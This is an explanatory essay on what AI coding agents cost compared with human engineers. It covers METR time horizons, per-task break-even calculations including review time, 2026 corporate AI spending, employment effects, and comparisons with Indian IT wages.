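*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different ways of specifying the same coding tasks and found that careful wording substantially reduced token use on some of them. It also describes an inexpensive preliminary test that predicts a new task's cost.

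### From a time horizon to an hourly price

To compare an agent's bill with an engineer's pay, a firm needs to know how much human work the agent's attempt replaces. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

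METR pays experienced programmers to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, T is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the agent's chance of success is one half. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the agent's running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

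An agent's hourly price is the cost of one attempt divided by the hours a person would need for the task. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours. If each attempt at such a task costs $6, the agent's price is $3 an hour. Because half the attempts fail, the computing cost is $12 per completed task, or $6 per hour of completed work, before any human review.

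This price can make the agent look cheaper than it is compared with an employee, because the programmers METR hires are new to the code, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the code might finish the same two-hour task in one hour, and the agent would then cost $12 for each hour of that employee's work it replaced.

### Ord's argument that hourly costs are rising

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the longer horizons were becoming unaffordable. If the cost of a task at the horizon grows faster than the horizon, each new model costs more per hour of human work than the last. METR's trend would then show what AI can do regardless of price, and businesses would have to wait for prices to fall before using those capabilities.

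Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending on tests, because METR keeps running a model until its results stop improving, and sometimes well past that point. He instead used a METR chart that plots time horizon against the cost allowed per task. He looked for the point on each model's curve with the lowest hourly price, which he called the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthened the horizon by only 1%.

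| Model | Lower hourly price | Higher hourly price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its results level off |

An engineer costs about $120 an hour on the same chart. By these figures, GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, or about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On the two-hour task, it cost as much as the engineer and failed half the time.

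Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly prices, at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He was puzzled that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 looked so expensive. METR had estimated their prices from those of the older o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs might be several times lower.

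### The reply from METR's individual runs

A critic of Ord's argument later took each run in METR's records, multiplied the number of tokens by the model's average token price, and divided the result by the cost of a person doing the same task. At a ratio of 3%, for example, a task that takes $240 of an engineer's time costs $7.20 in computing.

The first test covered tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as each model's 50% horizon. For the tasks they solved, the best recent models had a median ratio of AI cost to human cost of about 3%. That ratio had not risen across successive models, although their horizons had grown from minutes to hours. Bills had gone up because the models were completing longer tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person.

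The critic then checked whether a few very expensive successes on long tasks were driving the trend. They were not, since longer solved tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones. But agents solve few of the longest tasks, and probably the ones that happen to be cheap, so the lower ratios don't mean that agents become more efficient as work gets longer.

The third test put a limit on spending. A run counted as a success only if it solved the task for less than a set fraction of the human cost:

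chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the limit

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least one half. Affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cost limit and with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of human cost. The strictest limit allows $3.75 for each hour of work by an engineer who costs $120 an hour. It excluded some models, but enough remained to keep the trend at nearly the same pace.

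### Spending limits and actual spending

The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord's chart shows the most that an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost much less. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but the tasks of that length that it solved had a median cost of $1.29.

Raising the limit lengthens the horizon partly because the agent can then finish a few tasks of four hours or more, and METR's curve includes those successes. Ord's method then divides a limit high enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. The critic estimates that this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Such large differences in error between models could also create a trend where none exists.

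METR's chart is good evidence for the narrower claim that the last part of a model's measured horizon requires a much higher spending limit. The run records are better evidence of what typical work costs and whether that cost is rising, because they contain the tokens used on each task and cover more models, including newer ones.

The 3% figure leaves out failed attempts, which a firm also has to pay for. When the critic included them, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models. The spending limit also caps how much failures can add to the cost. If a firm stops every attempt at 1/32 of the human cost and half succeed, computing costs at most 1/16 of the human cost per success, or $15 for a two-hour task.

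The critic also had to assume that agents read and write equal numbers of tokens, because METR's data gives only the total. Bai and colleagues found that agents read far more tokens than they write and that most of the tokens they read are billed at the low cached price, so this assumption probably overstates what agents cost. The critic's estimates were reasonably close to the true cost on the few tasks for which METR had recorded it.

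Judging from these runs, the price of computing was not stopping firms from using agents on tasks near the agents' horizons. Some of Ord's concern could still apply to a model's newest abilities, which may at first require an expensive version or a lot of computing. Neither analysis includes the time people spend checking the work.

### Longer tasks and lower prices in late 2026

GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An engineer at $120 an hour would cost $3,240 for 27 hours of work. If an agent still costs 3% as much as an engineer, its attempt at the same task costs about $97.

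For its previous set of about 230 tasks, METR (2026) warned that the true time horizon could often be half or double the estimate. The trend is more dependable. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

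*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A firm whose repairs mostly take an engineer ten minutes may gain little from a model with a longer horizon.

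Agents also do less well on companies' real work. When OpenAI measured how much agents help its own researchers, the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, the horizons projected from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

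METR's choice of tasks explains at least part of the gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much of an engineer's work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. An agent's success rate on a firm's own tasks is therefore much more useful for estimating what the firm will save than the 27-hour figure.

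The price of any given level of AI performance is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI, which tracks the development of AI. Epoch looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year.

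In January 2025, for instance, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest for newly reached scores, at a rate of 75-fold a year, but the decline slowed to about fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye call such tests an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. None of the five tests measures coding, so the price of a finished repair may be falling at a different rate.

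The cost ratio can hold steady at 3% while prices fall thirteenfold a year, because Epoch tracks the price of a fixed level of performance and the ratio is based on the best models, which take on longer tasks over time. A firm with the same repairs to make each year benefits from the falling price, but a firm that always gives its agents the longest tasks they can manage may see its bill rise.

### A three-hour task with retries and review

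Suppose a programming task takes an engineer three hours, or $360 at $120 an hour. At the 3% ratio, an agent's attempt costs about $11. Assume the attempt succeeds 46% of the time, the rate for OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, and an engineer spends half an hour reviewing each attempt. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the task by hand.

An attempt replaces 1.38 hours of engineering on average (46% of three hours). Review takes half an hour, so the net saving is 0.88 hours and the break-even wage is $11 divided by 0.88, or $12.50 an hour. In the formula from the first section, c is $11 and v is 71%, because people still spend that share of the original three hours on review and on the tasks the agent fails.

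The table shows the break-even wage for different review times. The first price assumes a thirteenfold fall in the cost of the attempt, and the last is ten times today's assumed price.

| Review of each attempt | Attempt costs $0.85 | Attempt costs $11 | Attempt costs $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $8 | $80 |
| 30 minutes | $1 | $12.50 | $125 |
| 60 minutes | $2.20 | $29 | $290 |
| 75 minutes | $6.50 | $85 | $850 |
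| 90 minutes | Never cheaper | Never cheaper | Never cheaper |

At $11 an attempt, the agent is cheaper than an engineer who costs $120 an hour as long as review takes less than about 77 minutes. If review takes an hour, the agent costs more than a programmer at $25 an hour. Beyond 83 minutes, review takes longer than the time the agent saves, so the agent would not save money even if computing were free.

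If an AI agent's attempt costs $11 in computing and an engineer costs $120 an hour, review costs more than computing once it takes longer than five and a half minutes, which is the attempt's price divided by the engineer's hourly cost. A half-hour review costs $60. If the price of computing fell thirteenfold, the threshold would drop to about 25 seconds.

The agent saves the firm about $95 per task after paying for computing and review. Cutting the price of an attempt to one-thirteenth would add only about $10 to that. Halving the review time would add $30, and raising the success rate from 46% to 60% would add $50. A firm in this position should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes or produces code that is easier to check.

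As in Huang's calculation, a second attempt is much less likely to succeed than the first. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an even chance of success, half of all first attempts succeed, but a second attempt after a failure succeeds only one time in six.

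On a three-hour task, that saves an average of 30 minutes, which a half-hour review would use up. If free automatic tests replaced the review, the second attempt would cost $11 and save $60, and up to four attempts would be worth paying for before giving the task to an engineer. But code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain or miss what the user needed, so many firms will want a person to read it.

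These figures assume that a failed attempt is worthless. If it helps the engineer find the fault and saves half an hour of work, the firm gains another $32 per task on average. But if an attempt looks correct and breaks something later, an engineer who spends a day repairing the damage would cost the firm $960, as much as the agent saves on ten tasks.

### Tasks longer than the horizon

Agents are less likely to succeed at longer tasks. A simple model assumes the same risk of failure in every hour of work. Under that assumption, an agent with a four-hour horizon would complete half of four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 16-hour tasks. Real agents can do better if tests along the way let them catch and correct their mistakes.

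Suppose each attempt costs 3% as much as an engineer, retries are independent and automatic tests recognise a correct result. A 20-hour task, five times the horizon, would take 32 attempts on average, so computing alone would cost 96% as much as the engineer. A thirteenfold fall in price would raise the break-even task length, at which computing costs as much as the engineer, from about 20 hours to 35. Doubling the horizon would raise it to about 40. At recent rates, prices take a year to fall that far, while the horizon doubles in less than four months.

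If a person has to check the agent's work, the agent stops being worthwhile at much shorter task lengths. On a 16-hour task, this agent saves an average of one hour of engineering per attempt, and the computing for each attempt costs about as much as half an hour of the engineer's time. Review therefore has to take less than about half an hour, which is very little for code that would have taken a person two days to write.

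Dividing the job into four-hour tasks raises the chance of success on each one to a half. The firm could then spend up to about 1.9 hours reviewing each task before it lost money, provided dividing the job and combining the results took little time.

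## AI bills at software companies in 2026

An agent's attempt at a three-hour programming task costs about $11 in computing, compared with $360 for an engineer. Yet in 2026 some large companies overspent on AI, and a few technology executives said it cost them more than their staff. A company's bill can be high even when each attempt costs little, because it depends on how many attempts the company pays for and what else it uses computing for.

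At $120 an hour, an engineer costs $19,200 for a 160-hour month. The same money would buy about 1,750 AI attempts at a task, at $11 each, or 80 every working day. If each attempt needed half an hour of review, reviewing them all would take more than five engineers working full time. A company whose AI bill matches its payroll is therefore probably using AI for more than ordinary tasks that its engineers check.

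### Uber's budget and its cap

Uber would have set its 2026 AI budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become (Willison, 2026). It then urged staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them by how much they used it. In April its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had spent the whole year's budget in four months, The American Bazaar reports. At that rate, it would spend three times its budget by the end of the year.

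About 95% of Uber's engineers were using tools such as Cursor and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Agents wrote around 10% of the company's code, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. One senior executive found the cost "harder to justify" because using more tokens had not clearly led to better features for customers, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

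By 2 June, Uber had capped each employee's spending on each agentic coding tool at $1,500 a month, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Someone who uses two tools can therefore spend $3,000. The cap doesn't cover other AI software, and employees can exceed it with permission.

Willison calculates that two tools at the cap would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for an Uber engineer in the US. That package comes to $165 an hour over 2,000 working hours, so an engineer who reaches both caps, using $3,000 of tokens a month, has to save more than 18 hours a month for the tools to pay for themselves, after subtracting time spent reviewing their output. Willison takes the cap as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber, but the hint is weak because a cap restrains only the heaviest users.

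Suppliers' pricing also helps explain the surprise. Willison uses about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI but pays each only $100, on individual plans that companies as large as Uber can no longer buy. GitHub has also moved its coding assistant, Copilot, to billing by use. A company billed by use pays for every additional attempt.

### Other companies with large bills

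Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios published the remark in April in *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), and other outlets repeated it as a sign that AI had become more expensive than people. The start-up Mercor may be a better example. Its chief executive said it spent more on tokens for internal agents than on employees, according to *‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (Bellan, 2026).

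According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), AT&T has restricted some employees' access to Copilot, Meta is reportedly limiting its spending on AI tools, and Walmart is capping their use.

### What most companies spend

Ramp, which handles business cards and bill payments, publishes figures from more than 70,000 US businesses that pay through it. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, from June 2026, reports monthly AI spending of $7,449 per employee in the top 1% of firms, $611 in the top 10% and $11.38 at the median firm, about the price of one chatbot subscription.

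These businesses use more AI than most. TechInformed reports that 56% of them paid for it in July, while 22% of firms in a Census Bureau survey said they used it, although the two sources measure different things. Still, the typical firm looks similar in a broader survey, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the executives surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in all of 2026, or about $17 a month. A few firms planned to spend far more, which raised the average to $2,068 per employee for the year.

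AI spending per employee can be low even at a company that spends heavily on AI for its engineers. Stanford's *AI Spend Index* has so far collected data on spending per developer from 352 companies that volunteered it. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, measures spending by individual users of coding tools.

| Source | Monthly AI spending per | Median | High spenders |
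|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, June 2026 | Employee | $11 | $611 (top 10% of firms), $7,449 (top 1%) |
| Barrero and colleagues, plans for 2026 | Employee | $17 or less | At least $233 (top 10% of firms) |
| Stanford | Developer | $356 | $2,015 (75th percentile of companies) |
| Jellyfish, May 2026 | User of coding tools | About $70 | $2,452 (99th percentile of users) |

Stanford's figures may be too high, because companies worried about their AI bills have the most reason to compare them with other companies'. Even so, Stanford's median is less than 2% of the cost of an engineer at $120 an hour.

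Ramp argues that hardly any firm spends as much on AI as on an engineer's salary, since even the top 1% spent $7,449 a month per employee, less than half an engineer's pay. But this average understates AI spending per engineer, because many of those employees aren't engineers. If engineers made up half of a firm's staff and accounted for all its AI spending, the firm would be spending about $14,900 a month per engineer, close to the $16,000 that The Next Web gives as a US engineer's monthly pay.

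Spending has also risen since June. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October the top 1% of firms were spending $10,200 per employee and the median firm $16.32. The top figure is volatile because it comes from a small group of firms. It fell by nearly 10% in August.

### Why the total grows when each task is cheap

When a task becomes cheaper, firms attempt work that nobody would have paid an engineer to do. The average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. In October, spending on tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic still grew slightly, while the average price fell another 21% over roughly the same month, so the number of tokens bought must have grown by more than a quarter.

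Some of that growth came from outside engineering. In October, customer support made up 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June, and engineering made up 72%.

Waste also adds to the bill, and some employers encouraged it. Amazon ranked employees by token use, then ended the ranking after some of them ran throwaway tasks to move up. Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

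Jellyfish looked for waste by comparing token use with merged changes (program changes a team has accepted) at 324 companies. The first 0.7 million tokens per user were associated with about 11 merged changes per million tokens. Beyond that, each million was associated with fewer than one.

Jellyfish's cost figures suggest that heavy token use can still be worth the money. Each additional merged change costs $37 in tokens when a company moves from light to moderate use, and $69 when it moves from moderate to heavy use. Jellyfish therefore calculates that light use is best if a merged change is worth less than $37, moderate use if it is worth $37 to $69, and heavy use if it is worth more. At $120 an hour, $69 buys about 35 minutes of an engineer's time, so the extra tokens for heavy use are worth buying if each additional change saves more time than that after accounting for review.

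This comparison is limited because companies that use more tokens may differ in other ways. Counting merged changes also leaves out prototypes and gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new feature.

Companies also use expensive models for easy work. Bain consultant Jue Wang said in ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) that many users choose Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, for everything, including emails. In September the most advanced models accounted for about 45% of the tokens in Ramp's data and 67.7% of the spending, so their tokens cost about two and a half times as much on average as those from cheaper models. A firm with that mix could cut its bill by about a fifth by moving half of its advanced-model work to cheaper models. It would save less if the cheaper models failed more often or needed more review.

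The bill can rise even when prices stay the same. Anthropic charged the same per token for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but the new version split text into more tokens. Jellyfish estimates that this raised weekly costs by 15% for heavy users and 21% for light ones.

Catanzaro's bill has a different explanation. His team does deep learning research, which requires computing to train and test models. Hiring more researchers couldn't replace that computing, so we can't tell from comparing the bill with payroll whether an agent is cheaper than a programmer.

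The same problem affects Ramp's top 1%. Its AI category includes rented chips and services for running models (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). A company that sells an AI product may spend heavily on computing to answer its customers' requests. That spending is a cost of making the product and doesn't necessarily replace any workers.

### Two firms with different bills

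Spending per engineer can't show whether agents are cheaper than people. Suppose two firms use agents for tasks that would each take an engineer three hours and cost $360.

| Per engineer each month | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill | $500 | $3,000 |
| Review time | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| AI bill plus review at $120 an hour | $2,900 | $10,200 |
| Accepted results | 5 | 40 |
| Cost per accepted result | $580 | $255 |

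Firm B spends six times as much on AI as Firm A and saves $105 on each task, while Firm A would have done better to leave the work to its engineers. A manager who looked only at the AI bills would restrict AI use at Firm B instead of Firm A.

Even the cost per accepted result can be misleading if a firm takes on extra work because it has agents. Suppose Firm B would have paid engineers to do only 20 of its 40 tasks, and the other 20 are small improvements worth $100 each. The results are then worth $9,200 instead of $14,400, and the firm loses $1,000 a month per engineer. It would gain by using agents for the first 20 tasks and dropping the rest.

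### Whether price matters to business customers

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* examines which tasks businesses use Claude for. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) sampled a million requests from August 2025 by customers who build Claude into their own software and pay by the token. They matched each request to a task in the O\*NET database and compared each task's average cost with how often it appeared.

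Across occupational groups, customers used Claude about 3% more for tasks that cost 1% more. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet they made up 44% of all use. When Appel and colleagues controlled for the type of occupation and how people worked with the model, a 1% higher cost instead went with 0.29% less use. They conclude that customers are not very sensitive to price and that what the model can do matters more.

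The data support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Tasks cost more mainly when the model reads and writes more text, and these longer tasks often save more labour. An $11 attempt that saves three hours is better value than a $1 request that saves one minute. Customers who compared each task's price with the wages the task saved could therefore favour costlier tasks.

The study's counting method also gives more weight to long tasks. Each record is one request and its reply, so an agent that makes 50 requests to repair a program can appear up to 50 times as often as a model that answers one question. The sample excludes any business that found Claude too expensive to use at all. Appel and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and note that it does not test how customers respond to competitors' prices.

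If the −0.29 did describe how use responds to a general price cut, a 41% fall in token prices would raise use by about 17% and reduce spending by about 31%. Spending in Ramp's data instead reached a new peak in October, so use grew by at least 70% from March. This growth gives little support to the idea that customers barely respond to price, though it doesn't prove that they are highly sensitive to it, because better models and new customers explain some of the growth.

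Price may have been too low to notice when Anthropic collected its data. In August 2025, AI for the typical user at a typical company cost about $5 a month, according to Jellyfish, and few managers would ration a tool at that price. By May 2026 it cost $81. Since then, companies have set spending caps and made cheaper models the default. What AI can do may determine which tasks a firm gives it, while price affects how many tasks the firm attempts and which model it uses.

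### Whether firms have cut their engineers

US employers attributed 87,714 job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, or 22% of all layoffs, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Ellison reports. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, gave AI as a reason for dismissing 40% of his staff.

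These explanations for layoffs come from employers themselves and cover all kinds of jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that some companies seem to be undoing pandemic over-hiring or freeing cash to invest in AI. In the second case, people can lose their jobs because of a large AI bill even if no agent does their work. Human resources executives see more effect in merged roles and avoided hiring, which a count of layoffs doesn't include.

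Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment records to online career profiles for 21,559 US firms, providing the most direct evidence on what happens inside firms. They counted a firm as adopting AI once it had spent at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row. They compared each adopter with similar firms that adopted later, using only the months before those firms started.

*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) found that headcount was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption at the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee. The increase took 6 to 12 months to appear and included engineering, sales and customer service. Adopters that spent less showed no clear change.

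AI may not have caused all of this hiring. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, and comparing them with later adopters only partly corrects for these differences. For example, a company that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit engineers at the same time. The gains were concentrated in the information sector.

The study also provides little evidence about AI bills as large as payroll, because its heavy adopters include firms spending as little as about $30 per employee a month, a tiny fraction of what the top 1% spend now. The data end in February 2026, so only firms that adopted AI by early 2024, when businesses mostly used it as a chat assistant, have two full years of results. Although the study is good evidence against the claim that buying AI usually leads firms to shrink, it is a weak guide to what the coding agents of late 2026 will do.

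Evidence on junior staff is mixed. Entry-level headcount at the heavy adopters rose by 12%, slightly faster than headcount overall. But Kharazian and colleagues also cite payroll research that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% after the release of ChatGPT. Both results could be true if growing firms that use AI hire beginners while many other employers hire fewer. Either result could also reflect something besides AI, such as a company's growth or a general slowdown in hiring.

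Executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues in March 2026 expected AI to reduce their hiring only slightly over the next 12 months, by 0.8% for graduates and 1.1% for other workers. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, executives reported little effect so far on employment or productivity.

So far, agents look more like additions to engineering teams than replacements for them. Sunday accounted for 6.3% of the week's token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025 and close to its share of card payments, according to *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026). If agents worked mostly on their own, they would use as many tokens at weekends as on weekdays, and Sunday's share would be about 14%. Stevens infers that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Some of the pattern could come from AI products whose business customers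 are also closed on Sundays, but Jellyfish's records of coding tools are consistent with that inference, since 84% of users never run more than two agents at once.

It is harder to establish whether the same staff now produce more. In Jellyfish's data, companies that used more AI merged more code changes when their code was in a few central places, but slightly fewer when it was scattered across many. Merged changes are also only a step towards a product that customers will pay for. Nearly every engineer at Uber had AI tools, but management could not yet see a clear link between merged changes and such a product.

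## Programmers in India and other lower-wage countries

American software companies compare an AI agent with engineers who cost about $120 an hour. An Indian company can buy the same agent at about the same price, but half the staff at two of the country's largest IT employers earn less than $6 an hour. For the same task and agent, the wage in the calculation can therefore differ by a factor of 20 or more.

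### One agent at two levels of pay

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, pays its lowest tier of graduates from ₹340,000 a year, according to Makhana Mornings' *AI pay in India* (2026). That is about $1.80 an hour for a 2,000-hour working year, at the rate of ₹95 to the dollar implied by an NDTV report on an executive's pay. HCLTech, a rival, starts ordinary graduates at ₹450,000 a year and a small elite at ₹1.8 million to ₹2.2 million, according to Kanchwala's *HCLTech Revises Fresher Salaries With Top Hires Starting At ₹18 Lakh* (2026).

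The best pay figures for experienced staff are company medians, which cover all employees and not just programmers. Median pay at Infosys was ₹1,113,024 in the year to March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). At TCS, the median was about ₹844,000, calculated from another Business Today (2026) article, which reports that the chief executive's pay of ₹281 million was 332.8 times the median.

There is less evidence for American beginners. The table assumes a full labour cost of $60 an hour, which corresponds to a salary of about $84,000 at the average American ratio of full labour cost to wages. The agent is the one from the earlier three-hour programming task. Each attempt costs $11 and saves an average of 0.88 hours after half an hour of review, so the break-even wage is $12.50 an hour.

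| Programmer | Cost per hour | Gain or loss on each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| TCS graduate, lowest tier | $1.80 | −$9 |
| HCLTech graduate, ordinary tier | $2.40 | −$9 |
| TCS median | $4.40 | −$7 |
| Infosys median | $5.90 | −$6 |
| HCLTech graduate, top tier | $9.50 to $11.60 | −$3 to −$1 |
| American beginner (assumed) | $60 | +$42 |
| American engineer | $120 | +$95 |

The Indian figures leave out offices, managers, training and idle time between projects. The agent would be cheaper only if these more than doubled the cost of the median Infosys employee, or nearly tripled that of the median TCS employee. A graduate may also work more slowly. If the task takes a graduate six hours instead of three, the agent saves more time and its break-even wage falls to about $4.90, which is still well above a graduate's pay.

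The calculation assumes that the reviewer earns as much as the programmer. In India, half an hour of review costs about $2.20 at TCS's median pay, compared with $60 in the US. If an American engineer reviewed work that would otherwise go to an Indian programmer, the break-even wage would be about $51 instead of $12.50. Cheap review therefore lowers the cost of using the agent in India, but the programmer hours it saves are still worth less than that cost.

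The Indian firm should mainly look for cheaper tokens, because computing makes up more than four fifths of its cost per attempt. Review makes up more than four fifths of the American firm's cost, so that firm should mainly try to make code easier to check.

Prices are falling so fast that the difference in pay may delay agents by only a year or two. The agent would cost less than the median TCS employee once the price of an attempt fell below $3.90. If prices keep falling thirteenfold a year, that will take about five months, and the agent will undercut even the lowest-paid graduates in about nine. The American engineer costs 27 times as much as the median TCS employee, and at that rate the price of an attempt falls 27-fold in 15 months. If prices fell fivefold a year, that would take two years. The price of coding work may fall more slowly, which would lengthen the delay.

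### The price a foreign client pays

According to Infosys's *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26*, exports account for 97.4% of its main company's turnover. Infosys's foreign clients compare the cost of an AI agent with the price it charges them, not with what a programmer earns in Bengaluru.

Indian suppliers do not usually publish their hourly rates, but their accounts give a rough idea. TCS (2026) reported revenue of about $7.6 billion in the first three months of 2026 and 584,519 employees. (The press release has "crore", or ten million, where it should evidently have "million".) That comes to about $52,000 a year per employee, or $26 an hour, almost six times the median pay. The difference covers managers, offices, better-paid staff in other countries and a 25% operating margin. Clients probably pay more than $26 per billed hour, since some employees are between projects.

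An American firm with a three-hour task has several options. The table uses the same agent and a supplier rate of $26 an hour.

| Who does the task | Average cost |
|---|---|
| American engineer alone | $360 |
| American engineer with an agent | $265 |
| Agent with an American reviewer, failures sent to an Indian supplier | $113 |
| Indian supplier without an agent | $78 |
| Indian supplier with an agent, saving passed on in full | $66 |

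Outsourcing saves the American firm three times as much as the agent does. A firm can cut its labour cost by hiring cheaper people instead of using a machine, as a restaurant does when it hires remote cashiers. For work that has already gone abroad, the agent would replace labour that costs $78 rather than $360, so it could save the firm much less.

But the $78 leaves out the time the client spends explaining the task and checking the result. If an American engineer has to check the supplier's work as well as the agent's, and that takes more than about 38 minutes per task, it is cheaper for the client to try the agent first and send only the failures abroad. *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) reports that IT executives say they are losing some work entirely as customers use AI to do it themselves.

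Whether the supplier gains from using an agent depends on its contract. If it bills by the hour, an agent that saves 0.88 hours costs it $23 in revenue and $11 in computing, and saves about $4 in pay. If it charges a fixed price per task, it keeps the revenue but still loses about $7, because the computing costs more than the pay it saves. It gains only if it can sell the saved time to another client for $23, which leaves it $12 ahead after computing costs. An Indian supplier with more work than staff should therefore value a programmer's hour at the price clients pay, and one with idle staff should value it at the local wage.

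This calculation assumes that the agent replaces people on Indian pay. Infosys spent ₹951 billion on its employees worldwide in the year to March 2026, according to People Matters. That is roughly $15 an hour for each of its about 326,000 employees, which is higher than Indian pay because the total includes staff in high-wage countries. At that rate, the agent would be slightly cheaper than the average employee even if Infosys had no other work for the people the agent freed.

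### What Indian suppliers did in 2026

Clients want a share of the saving. Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that clients were demanding the same work for 25% to 30% less. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, reports similar demands from clients whose contracts were not yet due for renewal. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told her that these renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread, and mostly involved large companies that can measure what AI saves.

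In the example, the agent lowers the cost of the supplier's work by only 15%. It would have to succeed 60% of the time, instead of 46%, to support a cut of 29%. If a supplier with TCS's margin cut every price by 25% without reducing its costs, it would make no operating profit. Some suppliers seem to be counting on much better agents. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, said rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis.

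Contracts are also moving away from hourly billing. TCS's chief executive said about 80% of contracts in the segment handling clients' finance, human resources and similar work now depend on measured results. One person with knowledge of the matter said that share had doubled since late 2023. Under such contracts, a supplier doesn't lose revenue by finishing in fewer hours.

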